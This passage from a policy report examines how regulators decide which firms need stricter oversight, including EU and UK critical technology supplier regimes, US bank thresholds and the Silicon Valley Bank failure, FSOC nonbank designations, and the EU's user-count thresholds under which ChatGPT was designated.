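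Each single test a regulator adds is another chance to cover a harmless firm by mistake. If a regulator applies five tests that each wrongly cover 5 percent of harmless firms, and the errors are independent, about 23 percent of harmless firms will be wrongly covered by at least one. In practice the figure would be lower, because a large firm tends to be large in several ways and the errors would overlap. The regulator can also reduce it by setting each threshold high and using the average for firms that fall below all of them. That combination would suit digital firms best, as they are often very large in one respect and ordinary in the rest.

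### Designation by dependence

A technology supplier may have hardly any financial assets but still be important to finance because banks and insurers depend on it. The European Union and the United Kingdom have each created regimes that measure this dependence directly. The reason they might want to became clear in October 2025, when a failure in cloud infrastructure (computing that companies rent over the internet) affected numerous financial firms at once, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts.

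The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers suppliers of information and communications technology. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that supervisors designate critical suppliers using four criteria: how much a large-scale failure of the supplier would damage financial services, how important the financial firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The supplier's own revenue and market value are not among the criteria.

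Supervisors get their data on technology suppliers from the suppliers' customers. Each financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets collected these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers solve much of the problem of observing connections, because a supervisor can combine hundreds of them and find a supplier that no single bank would think of as systemic. The Spanish markets regulator, the CNMV (2025), describes how the EU authorities then assessed the suppliers with national authorities. A supplier has six weeks to object before the final decision.

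The authorities published the first list, with 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The rest include data centre operators and firms that make technology specifically for finance.

The UK rules are looser and set no numerical threshold. The Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out two things the Treasury must consider: how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The type of firm matters because a supplier to three of the largest banks may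 be more important than a supplier to 300 small brokers.

The Treasury normally waits for a recommendation from the financial regulators, who consider concentration and materiality among other factors, according to the Bank of England (2024). It expects to decide around six months after the recommendation, which usually includes three months for the supplier to respond. The Treasury designates a company, but the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, so Amazon's shopping business is not covered.

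Six months is short by the standards of financial regulation, but it excludes the time Britain took to create the regime. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring these risks in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, five years after the committee's conclusion. They covered the regional companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

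On 17 November 2026 the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3 is a payments technology company, the kind of specialist that a score based on bank balance sheets would not reveal. The Treasury expects the total to remain small. The regulators are taking comments until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

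No company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the UK list or the first EU list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but both lists name them through their cloud businesses. UK oversight of those businesses would cover an AI model only if the regulators considered that service systemic. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), that figure comes from an official survey.

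Measuring dependence also has limits. A bank may rent an AI model through a cloud company, in which case a register of direct contracts would list the cloud company but not the model's developer. Both regimes also cover only finance, so a supplier that hospitals, shops and power companies depend on would not qualify unless financial firms relied on it too. And without a numerical threshold, a supplier can't calculate in advance whether it will qualify, whereas a bank can do so from the published G-SIB totals.

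### Aladdin

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has also sold a software platform called Aladdin to financial institutions for more than 20 years. Other asset managers, insurers and pension funds use it to track what they own, estimate their risks and manage trades. BlackRock's head of government affairs in the region mentioned Aladdin in response to the UK designation.

Revenue, assets and user numbers would all give a regulator little reason to look at Aladdin, the BlackRock software that clients use to manage investments. Technology services, the part of BlackRock's accounts that includes Aladdin, brought in about $1.6 billion in 2024, or about 8 percent of the company's $20.4 billion in revenue. The investments that clients manage with Aladdin belong to the clients, so they do not appear on BlackRock's balance sheet. Aladdin also has relatively few users, because they are professionals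 at a limited number of institutions.

If Aladdin stopped during a market fall, many of the institutions that use it might be unable to see their current positions or sell in time to meet withdrawals, even though no money had disappeared. A short outage might do little damage, since firms can keep backup records and place some trades by telephone, but those substitutes would probably fail after several days. A regulator therefore needs to know how many large investors use the platform for essential work and how long they could manage without it. The UK criteria are much closer to this than any figure in BlackRock's accounts.

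Aladdin could also cause problems while working properly. If many investors rely on similar risk estimates from the software, they may try to sell the same assets at the same time. The UK regime aims to keep services running and restore them after a disruption, so it is better suited to an outage than to this problem.

BlackRock is not on the EU's first list, perhaps because DORA exempts financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains this exemption. Such an exemption avoids supervising the same company twice, but the rules for an asset manager mainly protect the people whose money it manages. They may do much less for a competitor that runs its own funds on the manager's software.

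## Setting and applying the line in finance

American law has two methods for deciding which financial firms need stricter supervision. A bank comes under stricter rules automatically when its assets pass a set dollar amount. Any other financial company comes under them only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, votes to designate it. Congress created both methods in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Since then, one fast-growing bank has failed before the main requirements of the stricter rules applied to it, and FSOC has not designated any company since 2014.

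### Asset thresholds for banks

Dodd-Frank set the bank threshold at $50 billion. A bank's parent company above that size had to meet "enhanced prudential standards", which include tougher capital and liquidity requirements, stress tests and a plan for closing the company in an orderly way. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and how much capital it would have left.

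In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and allowed the Fed to apply the standards to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to a Fed notice in the Federal Register (2026). The American economy had grown by a little under 40 percent in dollar terms since 2010, so adjusting for growth alone would have raised the original threshold to about $70 billion. Congress went much further because it now considered regional banks less dangerous than it had when it passed the 2010 law.

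In 2019, the Fed used its discretion to sort banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories (American Banker, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

| Category | Which banks it covers |
|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks on the G-SIB list |
| II | Assets of $700 billion or more, or assets above $100 billion with more than $75 billion in cross-border activity |
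| III | Assets above $250 billion, or a smaller total with over $75 billion in short-term market borrowing, off-balance-sheet exposure or the assets of nonbank subsidiaries |
| IV | Other banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion |

The $75 billion tests partly correct for the weakness of assets as a measure. A bank with $120 billion in assets would normally be in Category IV, which has the lightest rules, but it moves up to Category III if it borrows $80 billion in short-term markets, where lenders can withdraw their money quickly. But the tests don't cover ordinary deposits, even from companies with balances far above the insurance limit.

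### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Investors put large sums into these companies in 2020 and 2021, and much of that money ended up at SVB. The bank's parent company tripled in size in two years.

| End of year | Assets | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $51 billion | Just reaching the original $50 billion threshold |
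| 2018 | $57 billion | Far below the new $250 billion threshold |
| 2019 | $71 billion | Below the Fed's $100 billion tier |
| 2020 | $116 billion | Above $100 billion, but not yet on average |
| 2021 | $211 billion | In Category IV, with a transition period running |
| 2022 | $212 billion | In Category IV, with no stress test until 2024 |

The Fed measures a bank's size by averaging its assets over four quarters, so that one unusual quarter won't change the bank's category. When a bank is growing, this average lags behind its current size. If SVB's assets had risen by equal amounts each quarter in 2020, they would have been about $82 billion, $94 billion, $105 billion and $116 billion at the ends of the four quarters. The average would have been $99 billion, so SVB would still have counted as below the $100 billion threshold with $116 billion in assets.

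SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, which started a transition period. Category IV banks take the Fed's stress test every two years, and SVB crossed the threshold too late for the 2022 round. Its first test was therefore due in 2024, about three years after it crossed. The Fed criticised these long transitions in its April 2023 review of the bank's failure.

SVB did not last that long. It had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and were preparing to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning when regulators closed the bank. Two days later, the authorities used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, although they had treated SVB as one of the least dangerous large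 banks while it was open.

SVB grew from $57 billion in assets to $211 billion in three years. If it was systemically important at $211 billion, rules with a three-year transition had to be triggered at $57 billion or less to apply in time. The original $50 billion threshold would have been just low enough, and the $100 billion tier was much too high. A shorter transition could have solved the same problem without bringing dozens of slower-growing banks under the rules.

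### Whether stricter rules would have saved it

The Fed's April 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and to make it fix them. Barr attributed part of that slowness to the looser rules of 2018 and 2019 and to a policy shift at the time that discouraged supervisors from being assertive.

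Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a liquidity rule that requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed's review estimated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short under the full version of the rule in December 2022. Supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on three months before the run. The extra assets would have done little good, because customers withdrew roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits in a single day.

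An earlier stress test might not have revealed the problem. The Fed's main scenarios in those years featured a deep recession with falling interest rates, whereas SVB lost money because rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion in equity. American rules do not deduct such losses from capital even for the largest banks, so moving SVB into a stricter category would not have made them count.

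Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, called for an independent review in June 2023 and published its initial findings in September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. Starling, the consultancy that carried out the review, attributed SVB's collapse in part to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff and to the spreading of decisions across too many people, and rejected deregulation as a cause, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Supervisors had known of the bank's main weaknesses for at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*. Bowman had already pointed out in *Modernizing financial regulation* that SVB had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and argued that more findings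 do not make better supervision.

Critics see this as an excuse. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, argues that decisions by the Fed's own board made the failure possible. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the Starling findings as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, so they involve less new investigation than they may seem to. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Barr favoured tougher rules and Bowman is preparing to loosen them.

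The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. By June 2022, nine months before the failure, SVB had already finished growing and bond prices were falling. Supervisors could still have acted then, and Starling has good reason to ask why they didn't. But a bank with deep losses has few painless options. It can sell the bonds and admit the loss, or raise capital from investors who will want to know why it needs the money. SVB announced both on 8 March 2023, and the run began the next day. Intervention in 2019 or 2020 would have been far less painful, and supervisors would have had a stronger basis for it under the 2010 rules, though it is much less certain that they would have used it.

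### Raising the thresholds with the economy

The Fed is now preparing to raise its thresholds. On 7 January 2026, Bowman suggested linking them to nominal GDP, the dollar value of the economy's output. According to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, this would raise the 2019 thresholds by 41.8 percent. The $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion, the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and two others, Synchrony and Flagstar, would fall below the large-bank threshold.

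The case for indexing thresholds is that a bank's failure does more damage when the bank is large relative to the economy, so a threshold fixed in dollars becomes stricter each year without anyone deciding that it should. The ABA Banking Journal, a bank lobby's magazine, quotes Fed governor Christopher Waller making this argument. The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) argued that banks were moving into stricter categories although their risk relative to the banking system had hardly changed. Banks also say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting.

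*美联储，酝酿大动作* (证券时报, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that the Fed was considering raising the top threshold from $700 billion to about $1 trillion, and the threshold for some duties from $100 billion to about $150 billion. US Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist, the banks closest to $700 billion, would gain the most room to grow. In *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*, Holloway (2026) saw little sign of enthusiasm at giants such as Bank of America, which stay in Category I whatever happens to the asset thresholds. Critics expect more mergers among mid-sized banks, with less competition and more systemic risk.

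The Fed can change only some of the thresholds itself. Congress wrote others into law, including stress tests for banks in the $100 billion tier and the enhanced standards above $250 billion. The Fed added the capital planning, liquidity and reporting duties that begin at $100 billion, and created the $700 billion tier. A bill to index the categories, H.R. 6553, has passed the House Financial Services Committee but is not law.

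The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, has proposed linking some of its thresholds to consumer prices instead. It would update them every two years, or sooner if inflation exceeded 8 percent in a year, and would never lower them, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule*. In a separate proposal, summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the FDIC would raise the threshold for banks' resolution plans from $50 billion to $100 billion before indexing it. These plans explain how the FDIC could wind a bank up.

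Whether a threshold is indexed to GDP or to prices matters over time, because GDP usually grows faster. A bank that grows at the same rate as the economy would never cross a threshold linked to GDP, but would eventually cross one linked to prices. GDP is the better index for systemic importance, while prices may suit thresholds meant mainly to spare small firms fixed compliance costs.

Indexing the threshold would make little difference for a bank growing like SVB. Assuming even growth within each year, SVB's four-quarter average would have passed $142 billion only two quarters after it passed $100 billion. A bank growing at 5 percent a year would take about seven years to grow that much. Raising the threshold therefore relieves slow-growing banks for years and delays supervisors by only months with fast-growing ones, provided that supervisors also shorten the three-year wait that follows.

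The Fed has not yet published its proposal. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Fed still planned one, alongside a reorganisation of its supervisors into five regions. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman testified on 1 December that the Fed was developing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years.

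### Designating firms one at a time

Some of the firms that did the most damage in 2008, including the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks and lay outside the Fed's normal supervision. Congress therefore gave the Council power to place a nonbank financial company under Fed supervision if its distress or the nature of its activities could threaten American financial stability. Such a company is usually called a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI.

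The Council has ten voting members, mostly the heads of federal financial regulators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), a designation needs two-thirds of the votes, or seven when all ten seats are filled, including the Treasury Secretary's. The Secretary, who is appointed by the president, can therefore block any designation, even if the other nine members support it.

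Before voting, the members must consider 11 factors Congress listed in the Act. Four concern the firm's finances: its leverage (how much it borrows relative to its own funds), off-balance-sheet exposures, American financial assets, and liabilities, especially short-term funding. Three concern who depends on it: other major financial companies, the households, businesses and governments that borrow from it, and low-income or underserved communities in particular. Three more are how far the firm manages assets for others instead of owning them, whether a foreign supervisor already oversees the whole group, and the size, concentration and mix of its activities. The last is any other risk-related matter the Council considers appropriate.

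Congress attached no weights or numbers to these factors, so a firm can't calculate a score, as a bank can with the G-SIB method, and two Councils can interpret the same evidence differently.

In 2012 the Council added a numerical first stage to decide which firms to examine. A company went on to closer study if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met any one of five other tests:

- $30 billion in credit default swaps written on its debt, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
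- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in debt outstanding
- assets of at least 15 times its equity
- short-term debt equal to at least 10 percent of its assets

These tests suited firms that borrow heavily but could easily miss a digital firm. An American fund the size of Yu'e Bao in March 2014, nearly $90 billion, would have met the asset test. But savers in such a fund are investors, not lenders, so on a strict reading the fund would have had almost no debt and would have met none of the other five tests, however quickly savers could withdraw their money. The Council kept the right to examine a firm that did not meet the tests, but could do so only if someone noticed the firm first.

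### The four designated firms

The Council has designated four firms under this power. The last was MetLife, in December 2014 (American Banker, *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). None of the four is designated today.

| Firm | Designated | Released | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | It sold most of its lending businesses |
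| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council decided that it had shrunk enough to pose no threat |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council reached a different view after a new analysis |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court overturned the designation |

The best argument for designation is the case of GE Capital. It cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so the economy was probably safer by the time the company left the list. General Electric had other reasons to shrink its lending arm, but the prospect of escaping Fed supervision was an added incentive.

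Prudential is a harder case because it remained a very large insurer. The Congressional Research Service warns that the possibility of release can also let new Council members reverse their predecessors' decisions for reasons unrelated to the firm. If a designation lasts only until the next administration, a company has less reason to change its business, because it may do better to wait.

### MetLife in court

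MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled in its favour. She found that the Council had reached its decision improperly in three ways, but she did not decide whether MetLife was systemically important.

In its 2012 guidance, the Council had grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Three measured the damage a firm's distress would cause, and the other three (leverage, liquidity risk and existing supervision) measured how vulnerable the firm was to distress. When it assessed MetLife, the Council assumed the firm was in distress and considered only the damage that would result. An agency may change its approach, but Collyer held that it must acknowledge and explain the change, and the Council had done neither.

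The judge also faulted the estimate of damage. The Council had described how MetLife's losses might spread to other firms but had not shown that they would be large enough to harm the wider economy. Showing how much each company exposed to an insurer would lose, and whether it could bear the loss, takes more work than listing those companies.

The last problem was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, on the ground that Congress had not listed cost among the factors. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" had to consider cost. The same word appears in the Council's catch-all factor. Collyer also thought that a heavy cost might itself weaken MetLife and make its distress more likely.

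The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court has tested this reasoning. A later Council could avoid the first fault by explaining its change of method. To avoid the others, it would need much more evidence about each firm, which takes time to collect. MetLife's designation took about 17 months from the start of the Council's final review, long enough for a company that doubles every year to grow to more than two and a half times its size.

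### Guidance that changes with the administration

The Act has hardly changed since 2010, but the Council has repeatedly rewritten its guidance on how it will use the power. It replaced the 2012 guidance in 2019, under the first Trump administration, and replaced the 2019 version in 2023, under Biden. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 text, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

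| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Individual firms, with a numerical first stage | Activities, with firms as a last resort | Either | Activities, with firms as a last resort |
| Likelihood of distress | In the guidance, but not assessed for MetLife | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

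Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the Council would first examine an activity that worries it, such as a type of lending, across all the firms involved. If an existing regulator could deal with the risk, the Council would write to that regulator and ask for a written answer by a set date. It would consider a single firm only if this failed.

The Council would then make a preliminary study of the firm and identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the danger. Lawyers call this an "off-ramp", and firms would generally have 180 days to use it, according to *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. If the danger remained, the Council would take the final vote only if the expected benefits of designation justified the costs.

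The likelihood of distress could decide the result. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, and Fed supervision would halve the chance of failure while costing the firm and its customers $1 billion a year. If the firm has a 0.4 percent chance of failing in any year, supervision saves an expected $2 billion a year, so the Council should designate it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, supervision saves only $500 million a year, so the Council should not. Nobody can reliably tell a firm that fails once in 250 years from one that fails once in 1,000, especially when the firm is ten years old and has never been through a recession.

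Supporters of the proposal see this discipline as its main purpose, because if the Council can assume a disaster, almost any large company will look dangerous and have no way to prove otherwise. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a member of the Council, goes further. In a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025), he called nonbank designation "misguided from the start" and feared that an activist Council could use it to punish companies. In comment letters over the years, the fund industry has objected more narrowly that capital rules designed for banks make little sense for funds, whose investors bear the losses themselves.

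In a May 2019 comment letter on the Council's original proposal for these tests, the former Fed chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen and the former Treasury secretaries Timothy Geithner and Jacob Lew warned that the changes would weaken the post-crisis reforms and let risks build up in large nonbanks. In 2023, Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, cited an estimate that the extra steps would take six years to complete. A firm growing at 50 percent a year would become about 11 times as large in that time.

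The Council's record on regulating activities partly supports the critics. The Council can't regulate an activity itself and has to persuade an agency that can. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council used its formal power to recommend rules to agencies only once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012. It may have achieved more through informal pressure. Still, a Council that treats designation as a last resort depends on persuading agencies to act first.

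The requirement to consider cost is easier to defend, because of the MetLife ruling and because Fed supervision is expensive. The Council could meet it by comparing the cost with a range of possible benefits. Requiring the Council to assess a firm's chance of failure before acting is harder to justify, because the power is meant to work early and a healthy, fast-growing company will usually seem unlikely to fail until it is too late for supervision to help much.

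On 15 July 2026, the Council heard a summary of the public comments on the proposed guidance and said it would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Council did not take up the guidance at its next meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains in force, but the Council is unlikely to use it against anyone because it voted unanimously to replace it.

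### The 85 percent test

Under Dodd-Frank, the Council can designate a nonbank only if it is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, however much its failure would hurt the financial system. At least 85 percent of either its annual revenue or its assets, including those of all its subsidiaries, must come from or relate to activities that banking law treats as financial.

A hypothetical online retailer has $200 billion in revenue, including $25 billion from payments and loans, and $300 billion in assets, including $90 billion in loans and other financial assets. Finance makes up 12.5 percent of its revenue and 30 percent of its assets, so the Council can't designate the group, even though its financial business is larger than SVB was at the end of 2019. To meet the revenue test with the same financial business, the retailer would have to cut its other revenue from $175 billion to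 about $4.4 billion. Big technology companies were far from meeting the test in 2019, when the BIS put finance at about 11 percent of their revenues.

The Council could still designate a subsidiary that passes the test by itself. It did this with GE Capital and left General Electric, which also made jet engines and power turbines, outside the Fed's supervision. This works reasonably well if the subsidiary can operate independently, but much less well if it depends on its parent for customers, data and computers. The Fed would then be supervising the payments and loans, while the most likely cause of their failure would be elsewhere in the group.

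A cloud company that serves hundreds of banks would normally fail the test as well, however much the banks depended on it. The Council has a separate power to designate systems for payment, clearing and settlement, and eight such systems have held that status since 2012. This power doesn't cover technology suppliers in general, which the British and European regimes for critical third parties were designed to cover. The Council can't loosen the 85 percent test by rewriting its guidance again, because the test is part of the Act and only Congress can change it.

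## Setting and applying the line for online platforms

The European Union (EU) decides which online platforms need stricter rules mainly by counting their users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with harms that spread through online services, such as the sale of dangerous goods, and has a fixed threshold. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with the power of large platforms over the businesses that depend on them, and uses a presumption that firms can rebut. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates firms under both laws.

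The "systemic risks" in the DSA are harms a service causes while working normally, not the damage it would do by failing. The DMA isn't about failure either, but it comes closer to systemic importance, because a business that can't leave a platform would also suffer if the platform stopped. Financial regulators can still learn from both laws, since the Commission has applied them to fast-growing digital firms and EU courts have begun to rule on the results.

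### The 45 million threshold

The DSA's strictest tier covers very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, the Commission has to adjust the threshold to keep it at a tenth. Inflation therefore doesn't tighten this threshold the way it tightens the dollar thresholds for American banks.

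Anyone who sees a platform's content during the month counts as a user, even without an account or a purchase. A search engine's users are the people who enter queries, not the websites in the results. Firms should leave out bots and try not to count a person twice for using both a phone and a laptop. These rules still leave room for interpretation. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, according to the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, but nobody can say exactly how many people made those visits.

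Platforms and search engines must update their published figures at least every six months, according to the European Commission. Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply. It must assess its service's risks at least once a year and reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit, publish a searchable record of its advertisements, give approved researchers access to data and pay an annual fee towards its supervision.

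A designated service leaves the tier only after a full year below 45 million users, so a firm close to the threshold doesn't move in and out with every count. The Commission designated the adult site Stripchat in December 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025. The extra duties ended four months later.

The tier includes the gaming platform Roblox, with 46.6 million users, and YouTube, with 416.6 million. The companies supplied most of the figures on the Commission's list, but the Commission can make its own finding, as it did for Stripchat and Pornhub.

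Enforcement can take much longer than designation. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu on 31 May 2024 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to assess the risk from illegal products. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such a case (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

### Zalando and the shoppers it could not separate

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, disputed how its users should be counted in a case before the EU's General Court. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site. Only the sales by other companies make it an "online platform" under the DSA, because a platform publishes information supplied by others. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them should count.

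Zalando had based its estimate on the value of the other companies' sales. But a shopper who looks at their jackets without buying any has still seen their listings, which is enough for the shopper to count. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) reports that when Zalando and another seller both offered a product, they shared one page. Customers learned who was selling it only after choosing a size, which made the separation even harder.

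In September 2025 the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge. Since the company couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' listings, the Commission could assume they all had. The judges also rejected the argument that the rules were disproportionate, reasoning that a marketplace of that size can bring dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population.

Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the law would apply unevenly without a common counting method. The complaint is fair, but the court's approach gives companies the right incentive. Only Zalando can record what its visitors see, and treating missing data as zero would reward companies for not collecting it. The Commission now lists two separate figures for Zalando, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for other sellers' content. The smaller figure is well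 below the threshold, but Zalando was still on the list in November 2026.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT's web search function.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Six months to March 2025 | ChatGPT search averages about 41.3 million monthly EU users, just below the threshold |
| Six months to September 2025 | The average rises to 120.4 million |
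| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes the new figure, and the Commission begins to assess it |
| February 2026 | The Commission says it aims to finish by the end of March |
| Six months to March 2026 | The average reaches 159.1 million |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT as a very large online search engine |
| January 2027 | The extra duties begin |

A six-month average lags behind the actual size of a fast-growing service, just as the four-quarter average did at Silicon Valley Bank. If ChatGPT search grew at a steady rate between the first two averages, it passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users early in 2025. OpenAI published a figure above the threshold about nine months later. The Commission then took ten months to designate the service, and the compliance period adds four more. ChatGPT search will therefore have been above the threshold for about two years before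 the duties apply, which corresponds to the two-year column in the arithmetic of delay. Its last published user count was already three and a half times the threshold.

The January date comes from the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, although some early reports gave the end of November or December.

The Commission spent most of the ten months on whether the DSA covered ChatGPT, since 120.4 million users clearly exceeded the threshold of 45 million. It first suggested that a large AI model could fall under the DSA if a company built it into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* reports that a spokesperson later said officials would have to judge chatbots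 "case-by-case".

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web, and its written answers are a format for results. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued along these lines that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users. But a traditional search engine directs people to information, whereas a chatbot composes an answer, often without searching. The other possible category, online platform, fits less well because a platform spreads its users' content to the public, while ChatGPT normally replies to one person.

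The Commission settled the matter by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It could probably have done so sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as a search engine for the DSA's basic duties since 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine had proposed ways to designate it a year before that. A regulator can decide whether a service is in scope while it is still small, and then only has to check whether its user numbers cross the threshold.

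It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million people who use its search function are only part of its EU audience, and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. The Commission had not published the text of the ChatGPT decision as of early November 2026.

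OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. If they are right, the designation covers most of what people use ChatGPT for. If not, the Commission can still examine how the model selects and presents web information, but the risk assessment might not cover a teenager's long conversation with the chatbot about self-harm.

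The choice of which users to count matters more for a smaller service. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million EU users and 40 percent of them use its web search in a given month. Its 24 million search users are below the threshold, although its total audience is well above it. The Commission used a similar count when it designated WhatsApp in January 2026. It counted the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts, and left out people who only exchange private messages.

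### The gatekeeper presumption

Under the DMA, the Commission designates a firm as a "gatekeeper" for particular services. The law covers ten types of service, including search engines, online marketplaces, operating systems and cloud computing. A gatekeeper must meet three conditions, and the Commission can presume that a firm meets each one if it reaches the relevant numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
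|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
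| An entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers met in each of the last three financial years |

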